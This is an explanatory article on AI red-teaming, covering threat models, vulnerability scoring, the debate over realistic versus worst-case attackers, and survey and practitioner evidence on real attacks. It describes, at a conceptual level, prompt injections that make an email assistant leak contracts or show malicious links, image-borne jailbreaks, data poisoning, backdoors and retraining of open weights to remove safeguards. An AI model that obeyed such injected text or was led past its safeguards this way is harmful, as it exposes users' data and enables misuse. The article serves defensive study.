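# Practically exploitable and theoretical vulnerabilities in AI red-teaming

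## What red-teaming is, and when a weakness counts as exploitable

Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. In artificial intelligence, the target is usually a large language model (a program that learns from vast amounts of text to continue a passage) or a product built around one, such as a chatbot or an assistant that can read files and send messages. A red team may try to get dangerous instructions out of the chatbot or make the assistant act against its user's interests. The team reports what it found, and the developer decides what to fix.

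Red-teaming comes from the US military. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Cold War simulations of the 1960s, which planners used to anticipate Soviet threats. The red team plays the adversary and tries to compromise a system, while a blue team defends it and has to fix its weaknesses. Specialists in computer security and airport security later adopted the method. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed red-teaming among the computer security practices that the AI field should explore, along with responsible disclosure, which means telling a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

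AI red-teaming and conventional red-teaming in computer security have stayed more separate than that history suggests. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on conventional red-teaming. All the AI papers described a team exploiting an AI component, while none of the conventional ones did. But none of the AI papers reported the groundwork that conventional teams do first, such as agreeing the terms of the test and scanning the target. The review covers publications, so it may miss what commercial teams do in private. Its findings do fit Sinha and colleagues' criticism that AI red teams often fail to work out which attacker they are imitating.

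### Terms

Most of the vocabulary also comes from computer security. The examples in this table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness that could let someone make a system do what it should not | A web shop's login page accepts any password that is long enough. |
| Exploit | A working method that turns a vulnerability into an actual breach or harm | A thief's program logs in to every customer account this way and copies the addresses. |
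| Proof of concept | A demonstration that someone could exploit a vulnerability, usually short of causing harm | A researcher opens her own test account with a nonsense password and sends the shop a recording. |
| Threat model | A statement of who attacks, what they want, and what access, knowledge, skill and money they have | A lone fraudster with a laptop and a small budget wants card numbers and knows nobody at the shop. |
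| Jailbreak | A way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help | A user rewords a request that a chatbot has refused, and the chatbot answers it in full. |
| Prompt injection | Instructions hidden in material a model reads, which it then follows against its user's wishes | An assistant summarises a web page and, because of invisible text on the page, recommends the page owner's product. |

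Jailbreaks and prompt injections both work through text, but they harm different people. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the chatbot's user, and any harm falls on other people. The user is the victim of a prompt injection, and the attacker may never use the product.

The threat model shapes the rest of a test. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares choosing one to a bank hiring people to break into its own vault. If the bank fears burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope. If it is more afraid of a smooth talker persuading an employee to open the vault, it gives them personnel files, and lockpicks would only arouse suspicion. A team with the wrong equipment may fail to get in and leave the bank with a false sense of security.

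Software for AI red-teaming has the same limitation. CSET's post covers 23 red-teaming resources and related evaluation tools, and argues that a tool's design builds in a threat model. One of its examples is a tool that uses prompt injection to make a company's assistant leak confidential data by email. Such a tool cannot fully represent the risk that the same assistant destroys part of the company's digital infrastructure while working for an honest user, with no attacker involved.

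Some testers write out the threat model as a threat scenario, a chain of steps from the attacker's first access to the final harm. The chain shows at which step an attack would fail.

### Three questions inside the word "realistic"

When one tester calls an attack realistic and another calls it theoretical, they may not disagree about any fact. The word runs together three questions:

- Could a real attacker mount the attack, given the access, skill and money it takes?
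- Does the attack work on the deployed system, or only on the bare model?
- Does success lead to harm that the attacker could not otherwise cause?

Access is the easiest part of feasibility to rank. Verma and colleagues order attacks by how deep into the system the attacker must reach. Almost anyone can attempt a jailbreak, because it only requires typing into an application. Corrupting a model's training data requires access to the training process, so the attacker is more likely to be an insider or an intelligence agency. This ordering leaves out skill and effort. An attack that needs only a chat window may still take an expert weeks to develop. The ordering also depends on how the developer releases the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), every attacker has the inside access that only staff had before, and, as Sinha and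 colleagues note, the developer can no longer repair the copies.

The deployed system matters because few people use a bare model. Developers surround it with filters, search functions, permissions and ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe components can be unsafe in combination, and that proper controls can make a secure system out of insecure components. A test on the bare model can therefore overstate or understate the deployed system's risk. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of targets, on which an attack works under stated rules. An attack with a rate of 80 per cent against a bare model could have a higher or lower rate against the product.

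The added harm from an attack depends on how much more it lets an attacker do than the tools and models they already have. This capability gain is called uplift. According to Sinha and colleagues, critics fault jailbreak research for ignoring whether a web search would turn up the same content, and for pursuing small improvements in success rate instead of looking at what happens after the jailbreak. Verma and colleagues mention that testers may need to compare a model's answer with what is already searchable online. A jailbreak can thus be inexpensive, reliable and effective against the live product and still give the attacker nothing new.

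A hypothetical weakness shows how the answers can differ. A firm gives its staff an email assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the mailbox and writes replies. (CSET describes a real exercise with a similar threat model, in which outsiders try to make a company's assistant send them private data.) A tester connects the underlying model to a simulated mailbox and finds that hidden text in an incoming message makes the model look up recent contracts and include them in a reply to the sender.

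A real attacker could try this with only an email account and one employee's address. Success would do new harm, because the contracts are confidential and the attacker has no other easy way to get them. But the attack mostly fails on the system the firm has deployed, because every reply waits as a draft until the employee presses a button, and a draft full of contracts addressed to a stranger would be hard to overlook.

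Suppose the firm then switches on automatic replies. The same message now makes the assistant send the mailbox's contents to the attacker, though nobody has changed the model. Or suppose automatic replies are on, but the assistant can search only the firm's published price list. The attack still works on the live product, but the attacker gains only a document that anyone can download. In another version, the hidden text takes effect only when it is in the assistant's standing instructions, which two administrators can edit. An outsider cannot carry out that attack, and the administrators don't need it because they already have access to every mailbox.

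No single person is well placed to answer all three questions. The tester knows what the attack requires, the firm knows its own settings, and judging the baseline may take someone who knows what criminals already do. A tester with access only to the model can show that the weakness exists but has to guess at the rest.

### How software security ranks flaws

People who maintain ordinary software face more flaws than they can repair, so they have built several public tools for deciding which to fix first. All of these tools start from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier.

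The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. The current edition is *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. It has four groups of inputs. Base inputs describe the constant features of a flaw: whether an attacker can reach it over a network, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, whether a user has to do something, and how much damage follows. Threat inputs describe what changes over time, such as how mature the available exploits are. Environmental inputs adapt the score to one organisation's installation, and Supplemental inputs add context.

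Most people quote only the Base score. NIST, the US standards agency, supplies only Base ratings in its National Vulnerability Database because, as the security company Rapid7 (2023) explains, only the organisation that runs the software can supply the Threat and Environmental inputs. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the Base score as the worst case, without reference to any particular system. The score therefore covers part of the feasibility question and gives an upper limit on harm, but it doesn't show how exposed any one deployment is or whether anybody is attacking.

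The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) fills the last of those gaps by forecasting exploitation. A working group at FIRST has developed it since early 2020 and had 170 members by the time of *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023). The group records attempts to exploit known flaws, collects as much information as it can about each flaw, and fits a statistical model to this data. The model's output, which CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* describes as a daily estimate, is the probability, from 0 to 1, that someone will observe exploitation activity against a flaw in the next 30 days. A score of 0.02 means a 2 per cent chance of at least one observed attempt somewhere, whether or not it succeeds.

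FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises using the EPSS estimate only when there is no direct evidence of exploitation, because such evidence should override it. FIRST's introduction, *What is EPSS?*, warns against treating the estimate as a risk score, because risk also depends on how exposed the software is and what it is used for. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, raised more basic objections. It pointed out that EPSS could vanish if a couple of key members stopped donating their data, and that users can see so little of how it works that they need a very clear label saying what the probability refers to.

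The US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities relies on evidence of past attacks, not forecasts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which keeps the catalogue, sets three conditions for entry in its guidance *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. The flaw must have a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy, normally an update from the vendor. Failed attempts count, even an attack on a decoy machine, because the attacker meant to succeed. Scanning, security research and a published proof of concept do not count. Ease of exploitation is not a condition, so a flaw that any beginner could use stays off the list until an attacker tries to exploit it. A single well-documented intrusion is enough evidence, even for a flaw that is hard to exploit.

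These tools suit the email assistant badly. If its maker obtained a CVE identifier, the Base score would probably be high, because an outsider can reach the flaw over the internet and the contents of a mailbox are at stake. The firm that holds replies as drafts would have to account for that itself in the Environmental inputs. EPSS would have little relevant data until attempts against such products appeared in it. The flaw would not enter the catalogue until an attacker had tried it and the vendor had a remedy. The need for a remedy is a serious obstacle for AI, since many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, according to Sinha and colleagues. For products that nobody can update, CISA's alternative is to remove them from the network.

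Ranking has become more urgent as AI tools speed up the discovery of flaws. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to set their repair deadlines by four criteria: whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attacker gains. A flaw that meets at least three of them must be fixed within three days, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). At one large agency that CISA analysed, about 1 per cent of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and some 60 per cent could wait for the next system upgrade, CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports. Repair is slow even for flaws in the catalogue. According to figures from the telecoms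 company Verizon, quoted in the same article, organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

AI developers face the same shortage of time, and they have fewer records of past attacks to guide them. A red team that spends a week reproducing an attack criminals already use has less time to study one that so far works only under assumptions that favor the attacker. The engineers who repair what the team finds face the same trade-off. Whoever directs the work must decide how to divide testing and repair time between weaknesses that someone has demonstrated and those that are still conjecture.

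## The arguments for testing realistic attackers and for testing the strongest possible one

Before chatbots were common, researchers were already arguing about how to divide testing effort between realistic attackers and the strongest possible one. The argument began over image classifiers, programs that label a picture "cat" or "stop sign". Christian Szegedy and colleagues had shown that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call an input designed to make a model err an adversarial example. Dozens of papers then proposed defences, and many of them presented the work as security research.

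### The case for realism

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which security problem these defences solved. They found that well over fifty papers assumed the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture, may change it only within a small mathematical distance, and wins if the classifier mislabels the result. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could see, and found no compelling example.

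The standard example in the literature was an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The alteration takes expertise and may not work on a real car's software, whereas anyone can knock the sign over, and that works in any light and from any angle. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind. Simpler attacks were available in other examples too. A driver who wants to escape traffic cameras can buy a spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate, which would also stop a human reviewer from reading it.

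The real attackers that Gilmer and colleagues found made large, obvious changes. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches, for example, crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Many papers made the attacker too strong by letting it see the classifier's internals, which outsiders rarely can, and too weak by forbidding the crude changes that outsiders actually make.

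Gilmer and colleagues showed what this could hide by attacking the best available defence for a classifier of handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they changed the background pixels freely but kept the digit readable, the classifier got every image wrong. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, required no knowledge of the model and took a median of six tries to cause an error.

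Many defences also cause more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Let *c* be the rise in the error rate on ordinary inputs, *b* the fall in the error rate on attackers' inputs, and *p* the share of inputs that come from attackers. The defence reduces total errors only if *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *c* / (*b* + *c*). In one comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, *b* was about 13 times *c*, which puts the threshold for *p* at 7.1 per cent. Few products face attackers that often. The threshold also depends on the attack the experimenters used to measure *b*. A stronger attack would probably have shown a smaller benefit and a higher threshold, so even this argument for realism depends on testing with a capable attacker.

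Researchers have since made the same case for AI red-teaming, mainly on grounds of cost. Sinha and colleagues argue that systems have too many possible weaknesses, and red-teaming is too expensive, for a team to look everywhere, so it should look where real attackers would. They recommend profiling particular attackers from intelligence reports and the system's own logs, and updating the profiles often. They also praise conventional red teams for clearing away the easy flaws with standard tools before hunting for subtle ones, because attackers try the easy ones first.

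Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, add that testers cannot recognise a harmful output until they know the product. A writing aid for novelists may need to produce scenes that a children's maths tutor should refuse. They want each team to test against a safety specification that states what its product should and should not do. They also want the threat model to cover whether attackers know which model they face and whether they can keep querying it.

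The answers can rule out much published research. An outsider who must message a company's chatbot cannot assume unlimited attempts, because the company may ban the account or patch the model. Someone who holds the model's weights has little reason to hunt for clever prompts, since a short round of extra training usually breaks the safeguards. Wang and colleagues also want testers to favour long conversations over single messages, because models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable over several turns.

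CSET says the threat model also determines what counts as a failure. In one of its examples, the failure is a chatbot giving false legal advice to ordinary users, who act on it and may face a fine.

Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured whether teams that follow their advice prevent more harm than teams that don't.

### The case for the strongest attacker

The opposing tradition comes from military codes. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. He meant the physical parts of the system, such as tables, codebooks and machines. The key stays secret, and the correspondents can change it.

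His reason was that commanders across an army need to write to each other, and if too many people hold a secret codebook, the army risks losing it in any engagement. Kerckhoffs also argued against ciphers that take only three or four hours to break, which some experts considered good enough because battlefield orders matter for only a few hours. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, such as a besieged commander's report to the army coming to relieve him. And once the enemy has broken one message, they can immediately read every later message in the same key.

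*Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) recounts that the mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas draws the more general lesson that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a design should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. However, Kerckhoffs' first requirement was that the cipher be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically, so he did not assume an all-powerful enemy.

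Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which tells evaluators to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every query can qualify, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

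An evaluator must then use adaptive attacks, which means redesigning the attack after studying the defence. Carlini and colleagues had seen most proposed defences fail soon after publication. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than first reported. Existing attacks were built to beat existing defences, so their failure against a new defence may only mean that nobody has adapted them yet. Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a negative goal, meaning that the defender has to show that no attack works.

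*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which reports attacks on seven defences, argues that defences should be tested against an attacker who at least knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. It also argues that increasing the time needed to construct an attack from one second to ten does not make a defence more robust. Someone who judges defences by the attacker's costs would agree, but might accept a delay of several months as protection if it made the attack unprofitable.

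The two camps share some ground, and Ian Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, co-wrote both the 2018 critique and the 2019 guide. The guide's checklist includes whether a defence meant for security "realistically models some adversary", and Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that attackers may have little financial reason to fool self-driving cars. The camps disagree about what to do with attacks that nobody is likely to mount. Carlini and colleagues admit that limits on pixel changes match real threats badly, but they still test under these limits because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail against freer attackers. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the best solutions under these limits have not carried over to other threats. Both can be right, because failure under the limits can predict failure against freer attackers even if success under them proves little.

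### What each result can prove

A test against the strongest attacker supports a stronger claim because that attacker can do everything a weaker one can. Let *B* be the attacks that typical attackers use and *A* a larger set that includes all of *B* and more. Then:

average harm across *B* ≤ worst harm in *B* ≤ worst harm in *A*

If the defender can put a limit on the worst harm in *A*, that limit holds for every attacker who stays within *A*, whatever they know and however they choose. A limit on the average harm across *B* holds only while attackers behave as they did during the test. Attackers have good reason to change their behavior, because one who finds an input that works can use it every time.

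Random testing is especially weak at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A tester who tries a million inputs has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. Someone who searches for the failure on purpose may find it much sooner. This kind of search is useful even when no one is expected to attack the system, because if a powerful attacker cannot make a car's vision system fail, bad weather probably won't either.

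A test result is easy to interpret when the strongest attacker fails, because weaker ones should fail too, or when a weak attacker succeeds, because the defence is then unlikely to stop stronger ones. The other two results are much less informative. A weak attacker's failure may only show that the attacker was weak, and a strong attacker's success proves that a flaw exists, but not that anyone will use it.

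A failed attack by even a very strong team is evidence that a model is robust, but it doesn't prove it, because the team may have missed something. Mathematical proofs exist for some models, but Carlini and colleagues note that they generally cover only particular examples and small changes to them, so they don't guarantee how the model will handle the next input. "The strongest possible attacker" also always means the strongest attacker under stated rules. The digit classifier had survived determined attackers who kept within the permitted pixel changes, but it failed when someone drew a line across the picture.

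### An illustrative priority formula

A team with a list of flaws and a fixed budget needs an order of repair. Sinha and colleagues advise weighing the size of the risk against the likelihood of exploitation but do not give a formula. One possible version, offered here only as an illustration, is:

priority = probability of an attempt × probability that the attempt succeeds × harm beyond what the attacker could do anyway

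The last term is the capability gain expressed as harm, so a jailbreak that reveals nothing new scores close to zero.

The second term is hard to measure because a model's reported failure rate depends on which attacks the red team tries. Wang and colleagues point out that a red team which tries one successful jailbreak and stops will report a failure rate of 100 per cent. If the team also tries 99 jailbreaks that don't work, it will report 1 per cent for the same model. The term should be the chance that a real attacker succeeds over a whole campaign, which also depends on how much effort the attacker puts in.

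Suppose an online shop has an assistant that can approve refunds and look up customer records. Its red team reports three flaws and estimates each number for the coming year. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Finding | Chance of an attempt | Chance of success | Added harm if it succeeds | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers talk the assistant into refunds for goods they keep | 0.90 | 0.50 | $60,000 | $27,000 |
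| An attacker who has studied the shop's filter extracts customers' payment records | 0.01 | 0.20 | $5,000,000 | $10,000 |
| Customers get the same refunds with altered photographs of damaged parcels | 0.10 | 0.40 | $60,000 | $2,400 |

The formula gives the highest priority to the conversation flaw, which persuasive customers can exploit, and the lowest to the photograph flaw. The payment records flaw would have ranked first by worst outcome alone and last by success rate alone. If the three repairs cost about the same, the shop would start with the conversation flaw and expect to save $27,000 a year.

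### Where the formula fails

That saving is probably too high, because the same people can commit both kinds of refund fraud. Once the assistant stops giving in to persuasion, some of them will try photographs. If the chance of an attempt with photographs rises from 0.10 to 0.90, that flaw's priority rises from $2,400 to $21,600. The first repair then saves only $7,800, and the photograph flaw moves from the bottom of the list to the top. The probabilities in the original table were right for a shop with both flaws open, but the repair changed which flaw attackers would choose.

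Gilmer and colleagues noticed the same flexibility in attackers who would prefer to be subtle but may succeed with a visible change if they can't make an undetectable one. They also stress the order of play, because a defender who moves second can collect examples of a fixed attack and train against them, while one who moves first has to withstand whatever the attacker designs in response. Using a table of probabilities means treating the attacker as fixed, which is safest when attackers are slow to change or have no alternative attacks.

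The last term of the formula has a similar problem. If "what the attacker could do anyway" includes the shop's other flaws, each of the two refund tricks adds almost no harm while the other still works. Both could then rank last, even though fixing them together would save $29,400. This baseline should therefore include only tools the defender can't control. It also helps to group flaws that lead to the same loss, estimate the value of fixing the whole group, and score the list again after every fix.

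The payment records show a second weakness. Nobody at the shop has seen such an attack, so the 1 per cent chance of an attempt is a guess. If the true figure is 0.1 per cent, the priority falls to $1,000 and the flaw ranks last. If it is 5 per cent, the priority rises to $50,000 and the flaw ranks first. More testing of the assistant won't settle the order, because the figure depends on what people outside the shop do. An average also hides the difference between losing $10,000 every year and a small chance of losing $5 million at once, which might close the business.

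The break-even calculation from the classifier debate is more useful here. Suppose this repair costs $15,000 and removes the flaw completely. An attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, and a successful one would cost the shop $5 million, so each attempt would cost $1 million on average. The repair pays for itself if the chance of an attempt in the coming year is above 1.5 per cent. The shop's managers may be unable to estimate that chance exactly, but they can discuss whether it is above 1.5 per cent. Where the possible harm is many deaths, the threshold is so low that nobody can sensibly claim the probability is below it, and the calculation no longer helps much in deciding which flaws to fix first. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about counting failures, noting that a single set of bioweapon instructions may matter more than a hundred minor breaches of policy.

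The most serious failure concerns attacks that nobody has thought of. They have no score in the table, so nobody will discuss them, as they might discuss an attack with a low score. The preference for realism can make this worse, because a team that searches only where it expects attackers will find only the flaws it expected. Ready-made test tools have the same limit. CSET observes that tools that run a fixed set of prompts cannot cover new methods until a developer updates them, and that many existing tools have no active developer.

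Supporters of realistic testing accept part of this argument. Wang and colleagues want testers to look for harm outside the product's specification, because it could not cover threats that did not exist when it was written. Sinha and colleagues allow speculative threat models for discovering new techniques, if the team works them out properly and keeps them tied to reality. The practical answer is to set aside some testing time before any ranking and let testers use it without first showing that an attack is likely. The formula can't be used to decide how much time to set aside, because it includes no estimate of what they will find.

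### Ordering repairs and certifying safeguards

Testing against realistic attackers is the better way to decide what to fix first. The shop cannot fix everything, and it loses money if its engineers spend a month on an attack that nobody would bother to mount. Fixing things in the wrong order does some harm, but the shop can correct the order when the next logs come in. Wang and colleagues make the same argument about harms that build up over many requests, where a developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts and patch a weakness before most of the damage happens.

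Certifying a safeguard is a different task because other people will rely on the claim after testing ends. Knowing that the usual attackers failed tells them little about next year's attackers. A useful certificate would state that a team that knew how the safeguard worked could not get past it with a specified kind of access and a specified number of hours. Those limits make the claim testable. Under the rules of Carlini and colleagues, an attack that exceeds them does not refute the claim, though it may show that the safeguard is of little practical use.

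The limits on the attacker should still come from real conditions. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that a social media site that bans people after one forbidden upload may not need to assume an attacker with unlimited tries. Wang and colleagues see some value in giving testers the weights of a model that outsiders will reach only through a company's servers, because this can widen the margin of safety. A model whose weights anyone can download needs a harder test, because a certificate based on prompts alone would leave out the easiest attack, retraining the model.

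## What practitioners and red teams report

The dispute over realism depends partly on what attackers actually do to AI systems in use. Some of the earliest answers came from people who run or test such systems. Their accounts from 2022 to early 2025 don't cover the products of 2026, and the older ones mostly concern classifiers.

### Simple attacks on working products

At a July 2022 seminar in Germany on machine learning security, several people from industry told researchers that real attackers guess, as Apruzzese and colleagues recalled. Much of the research assumed more elaborate attacks. To find the most damaging change to an input, many academic attacks use gradients, which show how much a model's output would shift if each part of the input changed slightly. Calculating gradients directly requires access to the model's internals.

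*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022) looked for evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory by searching the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

They then obtained logs from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website, often to steal passwords. The detector used image classifiers to recognise features such as logos and login forms. In July 2022, it gave uncertain scores to 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted websites, and human analysts had to check them. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that an attacker might have altered to fool the detector. The other pages they viewed had confused the detector because they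 were unlike its training data, for example when a company had a new logo.

The attackers altered the company's name in the logo on 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. Some pages combined several tricks. Phishers had used similar tricks for decades against software that reads text in images.

This sample could not include the most successful attacks, because a page that made the detector confidently wrong would not have reached an analyst, whatever method its maker had used. A finished page also makes it very hard to tell how someone designed it. On their conference poster, Apruzzese and colleagues admit that real attackers may compute gradients, though nobody can prove it yet. The study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title: attackers use low-effort alterations, and these can confuse a commercial detector.

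In a Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark, not calculating an adversarial example. He also saw no reason to prioritize adversarial examples while detectors were missing so many of the more common attacks.

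Researchers still disagree about how much gradients matter in practice. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could do something similar by trying random changes and keeping the best. If so, gradients mainly make the search faster, and a defence that fails against gradient attacks may also fail against random search with enough attempts. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, considers gradient attacks impractical because outsiders can neither see the model's internals nor freely query it. It relies on earlier work by Apruzzese for the claim that evidence of real intruders using gradients is lacking.

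Microsoft's AI red team reached a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024. The team reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. In one case, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions were written on an image. The team attributed this to insufficient safety training.

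Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft cite the 2022 paper in support, but that paper's case studies include no chatbots, so the team's evidence on generative AI comes mainly from its own operations. These operations show that simple methods work, but records of real attacks are needed to show whether criminals choose them. The team offers one observation from outside its own tests, that handwritten jailbreaks circulate much more widely on online forums than computer-generated ones.

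### How much access outsiders have

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked people who build AI systems what third parties could access. Between April and July 2023, 271 practitioners filled in an anonymous questionnaire about one project each, though 70 answered only part of it. Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with the access researchers assume in the six most studied attacks. The last column of the table gives the share of respondents who said third parties had this access.

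| Attack | What the attacker does | Access | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data so that the model performs worse | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Alters training data so that a chosen signal later triggers an error | Training data and the running model's inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion, knowing the model | Alters an input so that the model misjudges it | Inputs and the model's internals | 4.1% |
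| Evasion, without knowing the model | The same | Inputs, but not the internals | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by studying its answers | Chosen queries and the answers to them | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | The running model's inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out a sensitive property of the training data | The model's weights | 4.8% |

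All six attacks were therefore possible in principle on some respondents' systems. Outsiders could often send queries and read the answers, but they could rarely reach the training data or the model's internals. Apruzzese and colleagues summarise a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants worried mainly about poisoning, an attack for which outsiders rarely have direct access.

The 6.6 per cent figure probably understates the risk of poisoning, because an attacker can also plant material on the public web and wait for a developer to collect it. Of the respondents who said outsiders could not reach their training data, only 47.1 per cent used no public data, and 10 per cent took more than three quarters of their data from public sources. Of all respondents, 48.1 per cent adapted third-party models, which could already contain a backdoor. The figure also leaves out insiders, whom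 Verma and colleagues consider among the more likely poisoners.

Research often overestimated how much training data an attacker could alter. Of 16 poisoning papers in an earlier review, 13 assumed between 10 and 30 per cent, and the other three assumed more. Grosse and colleagues estimate that at most 10.7 per cent of respondents took between 10 and 30 per cent of their training data from public sources, and that 30.3 per cent used no public data. Even these figures overstate the attacker's reach, because an attacker would normally control only part of the public data that a developer collects.

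A similar gap appears in the number of queries. The next table compares the limits respondents reported with the number of queries published attacks needed. Another 19.1 per cent of respondents did not answer.

| Queries | Respondents who allowed this many | Evasion papers that needed this many | Model-stealing papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | about 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
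| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | about 15.5% | – | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers concentrate on a query range that is rare in practice, and ask for more work on attacks that need fewer than 100 queries. But the gap is smaller than it appears in the table, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more. At least 24 per cent of respondents' systems allowed enough queries for such an attack, while 52 per cent would have stopped it. A firm can also change its limit at any time, and Grosse and colleagues say security assessments should not rely on such settings.

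Query counts are also a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest whose entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded on every page, with 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with the fewest queries consisted of two professional researchers who relied on extensive expertise in web pages and finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, after watching how their rivals did. The person who used 608 queries worked alone and finished on day 12. The team with almost 10,000 queries had automated the work and probably spent little effort on it. An attacker who can query freely might prefer that method, although it ranked last of the four by query count.

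Practitioners in the survey could report only the routes into their systems that they knew about. Grosse and colleagues also asked how likely respondents were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were too uninformative to use. The survey therefore cannot show how many attacks went unnoticed.

The survey also has little bearing on chatbots. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, and more than half of respondents had systems with small inputs of 10 to 1,000 values. Outsiders can query a public chatbot but usually not a private system of this sort, so the low access figures from 2023 are no reason to skip query-based attacks when testing a chatbot.

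### Weaknesses outside the model

Even an attacker who can send queries may not reach the model. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, describe how Facebook blocked spam. Its system first checked whether a program was posting automatically, then whether the account was fake or stolen, and then whether the account behaved unlike a normal user. A classifier examined the content only after these checks, and researchers usually attacked that classifier in their papers.

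The first check also blocked the rapid, repeated queries that many academic attacks need. Spammers who were caught usually couldn't tell which check had stopped them, and the same post could get a different response the next time. Yet Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found that only 20 per cent included experiments on real systems.

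Additional components can also give attackers more ways into a system. Microsoft's team therefore describes the system, actor, methods, weakness and impact separately for each finding. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a weakness as the system vulnerability that makes the attack possible. An attack may exploit several weaknesses, each of which may need several repairs. The actor may be an ordinary user who meant no harm.

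Their example is an email assistant like the one discussed earlier, except that a scammer's hidden instructions make it show the user a malicious link. The attack works because language models often struggle to tell instructions from data. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malicious software.

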